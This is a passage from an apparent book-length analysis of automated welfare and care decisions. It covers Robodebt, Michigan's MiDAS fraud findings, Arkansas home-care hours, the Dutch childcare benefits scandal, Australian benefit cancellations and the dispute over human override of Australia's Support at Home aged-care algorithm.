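The problem with Green's default is that nobody has tested the officials either. If they get 700 awards in 1,000 right and the program would get 800 right, people receive worse care than they could have had for as long as the experiments last. The same trial should therefore also test officials working alone, so that the old arrangement is held to the same standard.

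A decisive trial for Irene's authority would compare the awards made on real applications by officials alone, by the program alone, and by officials reviewing the program's awards. The program's awards are recorded before officials see them, so no applicant would have to receive an unreviewed one. A panel would then investigate each case thoroughly, without knowing where each proposed award came from, and decide how many hours the person needed. This assumes the authority has already decided what the hours are for.

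The panel can find out whether reviewers improve the program's awards by examining only the ones they changed, since the others are the same with or without review. If reviewers were as likely to spoil an award as to correct one, a split at least as uneven as 90 corrections to 60 spoiled awards would occur by chance in only about two trials in a hundred. A smaller trial with the same proportions, 18 corrections and 12 spoiled awards, would be weak evidence, because chance would produce a split that uneven more than a third of the time. The panel should also check a random sample of the unchanged awards to estimate how many mistakes the reviewers missed.

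The trial should last long enough for officials to get used to the program, because they may check every award in the first week and hardly any by the sixth month. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers recommendations for designing such experiments. The authority should also record whether each change raised or lowered the award, how long it took and who gained from it. Reviewers could correct 90 awards and still miss most of the people who, like Edith, play down their needs when they speak to the official.

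## Benefits and debts decided by computer

Irene Dale's authority could test its program before anyone depended on it. The governments in the following cases mostly discovered the faults in their programs after people had lost money or care, and often because those people had sued. An official who faithfully applies a bad rule will do the same harm as a program, though more slowly, so these cases are a weaker argument for bringing officials back than they first appear.

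When a program's decision does harm, the cause may be the rule it applies, the absence of a caseworker, or both. The rule was at fault if a clerk who applied it by hand, and could do nothing else, would have done the same harm. The absence of a caseworker also mattered if one who could make enquiries and depart from the rule would have prevented the harm.

### A false debt from correct figures

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. A program compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the program spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and recalculated the benefit.

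Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. She has earned A$13,000 in the year, so averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She received A$550, which was correct. On her averaged income, she should have received

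550 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$350.

The program therefore finds an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, although she reported her income honestly and owes nothing.

All the figures used in this calculation are correct. The mistake is assuming that people earn evenly through the year, which is least likely to be true of people who move in and out of work and claim benefits in between.

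A clerk applying the same rule with a calculator would also have arrived at A$2,600, so the rule was at fault. It was also unlawful, because the benefit depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight. The Royal Commission into Robodebt found that government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began. The commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*.

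Yet the commission also concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, as quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). A caseworker could have asked the woman's employer for her payslips and seen 13 fortnights of wages followed by none. Under Robodebt, she had to find the payslips herself, perhaps for a job she had left years earlier, and the debt stood if she couldn't. The commission also found that "people were traumatised on the off chance they might owe money", as quoted in LSJ's *Historic 475m robodebt settlement to compensate victims for crude and cruel scheme*.

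Officials had also limited the damage from bad rules because they worked slowly. Before Robodebt, the agency pursued about 20,000 mismatches a year, and at the scheme's height it pursued about that many a week. A bad rule applied by officials would have produced false debts at the old rate, leaving more time for someone to notice.

Matching records by computer did not have to lead to this. *The Automated Welfare State* contrasts Robodebt with a Swedish student welfare programme whose case officers explained how they had treated variations in income and gave the student an immediate chance to correct wrong information. In Australia, people could appeal, but tribunals corrected only 0.05 per cent of robodebts. According to the same chapter, the government also "gamed" the appeals. It could accept defeat in one person's case and keep using the method against everybody else.

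Robodebt affected about 450,000 people and has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Some people went without food, and two mothers involved in the class actions had lost sons to suicide after the young men received debt notices. Justice Jonathan Beach, who approved the latest settlement, criticised officials who were "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. This resembles Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's objection to judges who could never be in the defendant's place, although Beach was criticising human officials. Calling Robodebt a computer error would be agency laundering, because senior officials chose the method.

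Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. This is in addition to about A$112 million that people received in 2022 and the debts that the government had refunded or cancelled. A notice from the Federal Court of Australia (2025) described a proposal to keep A$403.55 million of the new sum for people's claims. That would be an average of about A$3,200 for each of the roughly 125,000 people who registered, if all are eligible.

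Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The law firm administering the settlement expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments based on individual assessments should start in mid-2028. Like applicants for care, claimants must choose between a standard answer soon and individual attention much later.

### Error rates with and without a person

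Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar assumption about wages and used it to accuse people of fraud. Employers reported wages by quarter, and from October 2013 a program called MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks of the quarter. A man who worked in January and claimed benefit in March might therefore appear to have hidden his income. The program then sent him a questionnaire about whether he had intentionally given false information. If he didn't answer within ten days, it could record a finding of fraud without anyone looking at his case. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

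The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made up to August 2015, which allows an unusually direct comparison:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By the program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93 per cent error rate comes from an earlier review of 22,427 fully automated findings. All these figures are shares of the people the agency accused, not of everyone who claimed benefit.

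The comparison favours human involvement, but it doesn't show how much the staff contributed. The cases that reached them weren't a random sample and may have differed from the rest. If staff involvement did cause the whole difference, extending it to the 40,195 automated findings would have reduced the wrong ones from about 34,000 to about 18,000, sparing some 16,000 people a false accusation. But more than two in five of the agency's fraud findings would still have been wrong.

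The figure of 44 per cent suggests that the procedure itself was bad. Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch in wages nor an unanswered questionnaire is good evidence of it. A clerk who had to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud would have made the same mistakes as the program. A caseworker might have telephoned the man and learned that he had never seen the questionnaire, but a rule against finding fraud without evidence of intent would have protected him even without a call. In 2022 the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

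### Nurses who could no longer set the hours

In Arkansas, a nurse asked the questions in person, much as Irene's official does. The state pays for carers so that disabled and older people on low incomes can live at home. Before 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their own judgment to decide how many hours of care to give. From 2016, the nurse still asked more than 200 questions, but a program used about 60 of the answers to sort the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Researchers had designed the groups to contain people who needed similar amounts of care, and the state set each group's hours.

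The nurse could no longer add hours for anything the groups didn't capture. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who needed help to get out of bed and use the toilet, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The amputee whose form recorded no foot problems was assessed under the same system. Scoring a three instead of a four on a few questions could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month.

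The state had a respectable reason for the change, because nurses had given different hours to people with similar needs. This is the noise that Kahneman and his co-authors criticize, and the program removed much of it. But the program also made errors that the state hadn't noticed. A legal challenge revealed that the software company had used a version that failed to account properly for diabetes. A separate coding error gave hundreds of people with cerebral palsy the wrong hours, mostly too few.

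A clerk working from the same faulty instructions would have repeated both errors. A nurse who still had her old authority could have restored the hours of a patient whose diabetes the program had mishandled, without knowing anything about the code. That would have protected her patient, but not the patients of a nurse who trusted the program. Correcting the code helped everyone with the same condition, but lawyers found the error only because they could question the program's designer.

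Part of the harm came from the budget. If the state had ordered nurses to spend less, they would also have had to cut people's hours, but they could have chosen whose. In 2018, a judge struck down the new rule because the state hadn't properly told the public that a program would replace the nurses' judgment. The ruling gave people a chance to object to the change before it took effect, but it didn't establish a right to have a nurse decide.

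### Officials present throughout

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the hardest case for a simple argument in favour of human decisions, because officials took part at every stage. For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare allowances, often amounting to tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their savings and homes. By the time the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, an estimated 26,000 parents had been affected.

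Much of the damage came from an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the state pays €9,000 and the parents must pay €1,000, but they can prove only €800 of their payments. If the state covered nine-tenths of the €9,800 in proven costs, it would ask for €180 back. In such cases, the tax authority instead reclaimed the whole €9,000.

A computer did help choose whom to investigate. From 2013, the authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and an official examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how the model treated applicants without Dutch nationality as a higher risk. The official received the score but no explanation of what had produced it, so she began with a reason to suspect the family and no way to judge whether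 that reason was good.

But officials also did a great deal of harm without the model, and showed the same faults that defenders of human judgment attribute to machines. Anti-fraud teams sometimes suspected everyone who used a particular childminding agency and stopped all their allowances. Staff demanded documents, rejected them as incomplete and didn't say what was missing.

A defender could reply, and would be partly right, that the officials weren't really exercising judgment because they believed the law required full repayment. The country's highest administrative court had upheld that harsh reading for years. In October 2019 it reversed itself and ruled that the law had left room to demand a proportionate amount. The officials had therefore been applying a fixed rule when the law would have let them judge each case individually.

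If this reply is right, human judgment still matters, but merely having a person involved is not enough. A ban on solely automated decisions would probably have done little for these parents, because officials made the decisions. The parents needed a proportionate rule, an explanation of what they had done wrong, and an official who was willing to believe them.

### A discretion that nobody used

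Australia had another failure after Robodebt. Parliament had given officials a choice, but the computer system gave them no way to make it. Unemployed Australians must look for work and attend appointments to receive their benefit. If they repeatedly fail to do so without a good reason, they lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and at the third penalty the benefit stops. They must then wait four weeks and apply again. The benefit is below the poverty line, so few will have savings to live on.

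Until April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse for the last failure had to cancel or reduce the benefit, depending on the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". The official could now decide against cancelling the benefit if, for instance, someone missed a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but turned up that afternoon.

No official decided whether to cancel the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials still judged whether the person had an excuse and recorded the failure, and the computer then cancelled the payment immediately. The system gave officials no step at which to consider anything else, and they didn't do so on their own initiative.

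The program kept doing what it had done before the law changed. The employment department's policy staff believed that the amendment would only support existing practice, and assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment meant. When the benefits agency asked about the removal of "must", the department told it that no process changes were needed. Routine quality checks didn't catch the problem because the people who ran them also assumed that the automation was lawful.

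Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 but didn't pause the cancellations until July. Parliament had also ordered the department to adopt digital protections covering matters such as fairness and transparency, but it still hadn't done so more than three years later.

#### What considering people's circumstances would have changed

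The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counted 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with 16 per cent of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

The department decided to compensate only people whose benefit would have continued if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, so by its own test the lack of an official's decision made a difference to about two-thirds of them. This is stronger evidence than the Michigan comparison because it concerns what would have happened to the same people, but it is still a reconstruction made years later by the department responsible.

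Some of the other 313 may be in Arthur Bell's position, in that a person who considered their circumstances would also have cancelled their payments. The department's approach implies that they lost nothing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman objected that their payments had still been cancelled unlawfully, and that it was unfair to make people gather old evidence to correct the government's mistake. The second objection is the stronger argument for compensation, because a person who can't prove after three years that she was ill one morning may have had a good case at the time. If her benefit would have stopped anyway, the government owes her an admission that it broke the law, but it is less clear that it owes her the four weeks' money.

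#### Conversations that changed the result

The same investigation found evidence that talking to people corrects mistakes. Private firms that the government pays to help people find work make the initial finding that someone has missed a requirement. Between April 2022 and July 2024, officials examined 18,170 such findings against people already at risk of a penalty. They overturned 27 per cent, or about 4,900, after speaking to the jobseeker.

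The officials overturned decisions mostly because of facts that the firm's record had missed or ignored, although the overturn rate alone doesn't prove they were right. In about a fifth of the overturned cases, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying. In another fifth, the person had misunderstood the requirement and, for instance, gone to the wrong place. Others had been caring for a sick relative or had been bereaved. This supports the argument that a reviewer helps most when she can learn something new. It doesn't show that people decide better than programs, because people at the employment firms had made many of the mistakes.

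The conversation also came late, because for people at this stage the computer suspended the benefit as soon as the firm reported a failure. Someone with a good excuse could be without money before anyone asked for an explanation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this unfair and recommended five days' grace, which people at earlier stages already had. This change to the program would protect people whether or not officials listened any better.

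Even a good conversation favours people who can explain themselves. Officials also assessed whether jobseekers were capable of meeting their requirements, and in one three-month period they decided that 51 per cent of 3,820 jobseekers were not, mainly because people had disclosed something new. In the examples the investigators reviewed, the result depended most on whether a jobseeker could argue her case and was willing to describe her private circumstances to a stranger. Edith Moss, who tells officials that she mustn't grumble, would probably have done badly.

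The government has responded mainly by funding more staff. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) describes A$44 million in funding, largely for "human decision-makers" who will consider a person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) says the department accepted the recommendations that concerned it. But the software also has to let those officials act on what they learn. AAP's *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* reports that the department's secretary told a Senate committee he needed an extended period to fix the software.

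### How the errors came to light

Routine review of individual decisions did not stop the error in any of the five cases. As with the sepsis alerts, somebody had to look at the system as a whole, and here courts, journalists and outside lawyers did most of that. Ng, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, argue that public law should be able to address such systemic faults as well as individual grievances. They also point out that Australia has no federal human rights charter, so people who challenged Robodebt had to rely on ordinary administrative law, unlike the Dutch groups that defeated SyRI.

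| Case | Was the rule lawful? | Was a person present? | Could a person override the result? | How did the error come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No, the law required income for each fortnight | Often not before the debt was raised | On review, but few people obtained one | Complaints, tribunal rulings and court cases |
| Michigan fraud findings | No, the program inferred intent without proper evidence | In about a third of the findings reviewed | Yes, where staff were involved or the claimant appealed | Appeals, lawsuits and the state's own review |
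| Arkansas home care | No, the state adopted it without proper public notice | Yes, a nurse asked the questions | No, the nurse couldn't change the hours | Lawsuits, which also exposed the coding errors |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Courts accepted the harsh reading until 2019 | Yes, throughout | Yes, but officials believed the law forbade it | Parents, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament |
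| Australian benefit cancellations | The law was valid, but automatic cancellation broke it from April 2022 | Yes, an official judged the excuse | In law, but the system had no step for it | Outside lawyers advising on another matter |

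## The aged care algorithm that Australian assessors cannot override

In the Australian benefit cancellations, officials legally had a choice, but their software included no step for making it. By contrast, assessors of home care for older Australians have, since November 2025, used software with an override function, but government rules forbid them to use it to change how much ongoing care a person gets.

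Support at Home, the federal program, pays for services such as cleaning, meals and gardening. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were still waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. A trained person still assesses every applicant, so the dispute is almost entirely about who decides the outcome.

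### From the interview to a place in the queue

An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that already includes some facts from an earlier screening. *Algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that about one interview in four now takes place by telephone. The assessor also uses up to 11 standard clinical tests, which cover things such as memory, mood, continence and mobility. Most people need only some of them.

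A classification algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level. It works in three stages, according to briefing notes that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law. The algorithm starts with what the person can do for herself, then accounts for how well her current help meets her needs. Finally, it considers "compounding factors", which make her care more complicated than that of people with similar abilities and help.

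The result is usually one of eight levels, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A one-level mistake gives a person A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year too much or too little, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

An official called an assessment delegate then issues the decision. In law the delegate decides, but for ongoing home care she has to accept the level the algorithm assigns. Australia has no equivalent of Article 22, but under the European guidelines on that article her role wouldn't count as human involvement, because she has no influence on the result.

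According to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025), the department insists that the algorithm follows rules and isn't artificial intelligence. That fairly describes the first two stages, which anyone can read in the Aged Care Rules 2025. The third stage consists of regression equations, which are formulas with weights estimated from data, and the Rules omit them. The tool is therefore partly rules-based and partly closer to a statistical prediction.

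Edith Moss might do better under this tool than at her own authority, because one stage covers the help a person already has. An assessor who recorded that her neighbour had died could change her result without overriding anything. The Australian tool isn't crude, and the objections to it would be weaker if its designers had forgotten to ask about neighbours.

### What the 2023 trial tested

The tool grew out of a royal commission on aged care, which recommended in February 2021 that a single assessment process replace the existing ones. In April 2023, the department began a three-month trial, mainly to collect data for designing the classification system. Assessors completed 22,002 assessments during the trial.

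The department hired the consultants Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough for that purpose. In their review, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has released, the consultants assumed that the new system would at first run alongside ordinary funding decisions without determining them, and they called such a period prudent. They understood that the system would be tested substantially before it came into use, and that the results would help settle how far a human decision-maker kept final responsibility. They wrote that it was "out of scope" for them to assess whether the system would work well enough to remove that person.

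The consultants also found that assessors had used some instruments very little. Fewer than 3 per cent of the assessments included the tests for incontinence or depression, which would be at most about 660 people for each test. The consultants thought this was probably because few people had met the criteria for taking them. Assessors also used the memory tests very little for the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

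The department later defended the algorithm by telling assessors that it was "built on data from over 22,000 assessments". That was true, but building a formula from data does not test the finished formula on people whose needs somebody has established independently. According to Liao, officials told senators in 2026 that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. The department has also cited more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm.

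According to the Hindustan Times article, a better test would have involved assessing many older people, recording the services they received, and finding out whether those services led to good results for people with different needs. The article finds no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used assessment answers to estimate how much support a person would need. The algorithm therefore seems to rest on predictions of expert opinion, with no record of how people later fared.

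A formula fitted to the opinions of many experts averages out their individual moods and habits, so it can be more reliable than any one of them. But it will repeat any mistake that most of them share. It also uses only the questionnaire answers, so its reliability is no reason to ignore an assessor who has noticed something in a person's home that the questionnaire leaves out.

The article also warns that each of the 11 instruments has an error rate, and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. If each instrument were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right for only about 57 people in 100. In practice, few people take all 11 tests, and one wrong reading may not change a person's level. So this calculation doesn't measure how often the algorithm is wrong, but it does suggest that the finished tool needed its own testing, even if the instruments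 were good.

### How assessors lost the override

Officials told a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That was more than a year before the program began. Yet in May 2025, the department's guide still let assessors override the tool's results. The manual that took effect on 1 November forbade it. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that the department didn't explain the change when asked.

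According to a message drafted in October 2025 for the people who run the assessments, assessors could override the tool to recommend a place in a nursing home or short-term care, such as end-of-life care. They were not to override it to move somebody between levels, for example from level 3 to level 4. The system would ask for a reason for each override, and the department would monitor how often assessors overrode results and raise it with the organisations that employ them. The department promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted.

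The department's staff prepared questions and answers for the objections they expected. One question began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and the answer was that assessors would use their judgment in completing the questionnaire. Another was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The answer was no, though they could choose culturally appropriate tests.

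According to the papers, assessors cannot override the algorithm because the Aged Care Rules prescribe the criteria for each level and leave no room for a different one. This explains why an individual assessor had to comply, but not why the government wanted the rules it wrote. An assessor who tells a family that the law gives her no choice is telling the truth, but a minister who said the same would be close to the agency laundering that Rubel, Castro and Pham describe.

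### The government's case

The best argument for the change is that officials had been handing out public money inconsistently. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said that the previous system incorrectly allocated A$4 billion, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. With a limited budget, an excessive award to one person leaves less for people in the queue. The department also pays outside organisations to carry out the assessments, under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. A government has good reason to worry that assessors in Perth and Hobart, working for different employers, will give similar people different awards. A fixed result also gives no advantage to applicants whose relatives write persuasive letters.

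This is the third of the four positions, that the better decider should decide. In October 2025, shortly before the change, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. But speed adds little to the case for the algorithm, because an assessor still has to carry out the interview, and taking away her power over the award did not shorten her visit.

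Rae's statement does not give enough support for the A$4 billion figure. Nobody can say how much money went to the wrong people without knowing how much each person should have received. If the government compared the old awards with the ones its algorithm would have made, it counted every disagreement as an official's mistake. The Healthed article accepts that the claim may well be true, but argues that correcting errors is different from building a system people can understand and question.

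Consistency is also harder to achieve than the department suggests. The algorithm gives the same level to any two people with the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers about the same person. One might write that a woman washes herself with some difficulty, and the other that she needs help. The inconsistency that used to appear in the award can then reappear in the questionnaire, where it is harder to spot. Careful training and supervision of assessors would reduce it. But according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian, the department had neither checked that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications nor enforced the quality controls in their employers' contracts.

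Rae told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input; it relies on assessors documenting their advice", HelloCare (2026) reports. He is right that assessors gather the facts, but an assessor who thinks the level is wrong can change it only by changing an answer. She should correct any real mistake she finds. If every answer is accurate, however, she is like Irene's official and can help only by recording something false.

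The assessor may also get the blame. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has attributed wrong outcomes to the people who filled in the tool. Some wrong outcomes surely begin with a careless answer. Still, blaming the assessor comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone, because she answers for a result that she couldn't change.

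### What the requests for review can show

People asked for a review of 989 decisions in the seven months from November 2025 to early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. Monthly requests rose about tenfold, from about 14 to about 140. The nearly sixfold rise that politicians have cited compares the totals without adjusting for the shorter period.

The department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests by early June. Liao reports that reviewers confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. The remaining 65 are unexplained. Reviewers changed or set aside 59 per cent of the 224 decisions they are known to have ruled on. If they also ruled on the other 65, the share could be from 46 to 68 per cent.

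Critics could easily misuse that percentage. People who ask for a review mostly believe they got too little, and some have a daughter or an advocate who agrees with them. Hardly anyone asks for less money, so the figures can't show how often the algorithm gives too much. They also leave out people who were too ill to write or didn't know they had 28 days to do so. If assessors worked at roughly the pace of the previous year, fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review. The provider association Ageing Australia has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These are also a selective sample, because nobody collects examples of correct awards.

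The rise in requests doesn't prove that decisions got worse, either. Assessors could once settle a disagreement with the family in person, but now they have to tell the family to write to the department, so disputes that used to go unrecorded are now counted. The program was also new, and newspapers were calling its algorithm faulty.

The rules that prevent an assessor from choosing a different level presumably apply to a reviewer too. If so, most of the 132 changed decisions must have come from correcting the answers or how somebody had applied the rules. They would then support the department's claim that wrong results begin with wrong inputs. The cases that an override is meant for, in which every answer is right and the level is still wrong, might be among the 92 that reviewers confirmed.

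### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating in April and published a 104-page report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. One was to give people a way to seek review, provide plain-language explanations and make the algorithms public. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives a fairly full account of the report.

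Anderson said that the department had relied on trials and consultations about earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The main justification assessors were given for the system was that the law left them no choice, but Anderson said the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal ...", Orange City Life reported.

He said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box." A year earlier, someone in the department had written in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. These descriptions don't contradict each other, because a formula can be simple enough for any statistician to follow and still be a mystery to an applicant who can't see it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, nearly a year after the algorithm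 began setting people's funding. Anderson said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce anyone's result.

Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so his report can't refute Rae's claim that the tool is more accurate than what came before. It does undermine the government's confidence in that claim, because the evidence the government cites was about something else. It also raises complaints that would stand even if the tool were very accurate. An applicant who can't find out how her answers produced level 3 can't argue for her interests in the way Vredenburgh thinks an institution must allow.

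The most important of his ten recommendations is that delegates should have the power to substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The second ground is much broader than the first. To show that a result is clinically inappropriate, a delegate must rely on a fact about the person's condition, which other clinicians can dispute. But more care is in nearly everyone's best interests, so the second ground might justify raising almost any award, and the budget would soon run out. Parliament could deal with this by requiring a written reason tied to need. The department "noted" the recommendation but did not accept it.

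### Adding a rule or adding a person

The algorithm can miss how quickly a person's needs will grow. Motor neurone disease is a fatal illness that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, often within a few years. On the day of the interview, a man with the disease might be able to do exactly as much as a man with arthritis, and have as much help from his wife. By the next spring he may be unable to stand, while the man with arthritis will need roughly the same care as before. This difference matters most for his place in the queue, because help that arrives in nine months may be of no use to him. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) argued that investigating complaints was not enough and that the algorithm itself needed to be examined.

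On 3 June 2026, the government announced a special priority pathway for people with the disease. Rae later said that he was "not satisfied" with how the tool set priorities, according to HelloCare (2026). Like a new field on Edith's form, the pathway helps everyone it covers, including people who would never complain, but it does nothing for someone with another illness that progresses as fast. An assessor with an override could help that person the same afternoon, but only if she recognised the danger.

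The government also began a three-month departmental review of the tool. Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reports that the review excluded whether a person should be able to change the result. The opposition health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors change the result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong.

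The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored the bill, and the Senate passed it on 2 July. The government, which had opposed the bill, promised its own form of human oversight at about the same time. The government moved to shut down debate in the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and the bill stalled, according to Aged Care Insite.

The government's alternative still doesn't let assessors change the award. Under an escalation pathway announced in July, a clinical delegate can refer a complex case to the department if the result doesn't reflect the person's needs. According to Liao, assessors may change the inputs, but the algorithm still sets the funding. Another route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. Anderson doubted that the July procedure was enough.

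Under the bill, an assessor who notices that a level is wrong can change it at once, but so can an assessor with only a hunch. Under the pathway, the assessor has to persuade a delegate to refer the case, then wait for the department to agree. Suppose 100 people in a month get a level that is too low even though every answer is correct. If noticing, referral and agreement each happen seven times in ten, about 34 people get the right level under the pathway, compared with 70 under the bill. The pathway's extra steps should also stop some bad changes. They would be worth having if assessors' hunches were mostly wrong, but the government hasn't published evidence that they are.

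According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let assessors intervene when the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. Allowing only upward changes makes sense if too little care does more harm than too much, but it also costs more. The money may be there in the short run, since a member of parliament told the House that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. But moving one person into a higher priority category pushes others, who won't know why, further back in the queue.

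In November 2026, a Senate committee made 19 recommendations in its interim report on Support at Home. It urged the government to change the law at once to allow a person to intervene at the point of assessment. It also asked the department to review how much older people pay towards their own services, as Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed the tool alongside long waits, rising prices and co-payments as causes of older people's decline. An override wouldn't solve those other problems, because someone whom an assessor moves up to level 5 may still wait months for the money and then be unable to afford her share.

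An independent review of both the classification and the priority mechanisms is due to report in the first half of 2027. It would be most useful if it had clinicians examine a random sample of assessed people, including some who never complained, without knowing their assigned levels. Neither the trial nor the Ombudsman did this.

### What each side thinks the assessor is for

Pocock asked officials what the point of the assessors was if they couldn't override the algorithm and it ignored their qualitative observations. The answers in this dispute correspond to the four positions.

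The government sees the assessor's role as giving accurate facts to an algorithm that makes better decisions than the assessor would. The government's new pathways move it closer to the fourth position, that a machine may decide if a person can intervene, but only for cases it regards as complex or exceptional.

The Coalition, Australia's main opposition, combines two arguments. Ruston said that older people "should not be reduced to a score generated by a computer" and that technology must never replace professional judgment. In *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments* (2026), her colleague Andrew Wallace welcomed the Senate vote and contrasted compassion and common sense with a "soulless computer algorithm". Taken literally, these statements express the first position, because better accuracy wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to soullessness.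 But Ruston also cites cases in which the tool underestimated someone's needs, and those support the second position, that a human must decide because cases differ. The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) relies on the second position more consistently, defending assessors' discretion to make professional determinations and using motor neurone disease as its example.

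The human rights and age discrimination commissioners asked for human oversight together with transparency and accessible review, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). This is the fourth position, and Anderson's recommendations are also based mainly on it.

Ruston's bill is more moderate than the speeches in its favour. It keeps the algorithm but lets a qualified person change its result, so it would enact the fourth position rather than the first. Most assessors would presumably accept most results, so an older person who believes that a human owes her a decision would usually get an assessor who had read the algorithm's result and seen no reason to change it. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about whether the power to intervene should belong to the person who did the interview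 or to someone in the department who has read the file.

The evidence about human review suggests that the interviewer is better placed to override the result, because she may know something that the tool doesn't take into account. She is also the person most likely to be swayed by a persuasive applicant, so the department would need written reasons for each change. It could also compare those reasons across its contractors to find out which questions are missing from the questionnaire.

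### Budgets for disability support

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support, is moving in a similar direction. An official or contractor will assess a participant's needs, and a computer-guided planning tool will then generate the budget. Healthed reports that critics call this "robo-planning".

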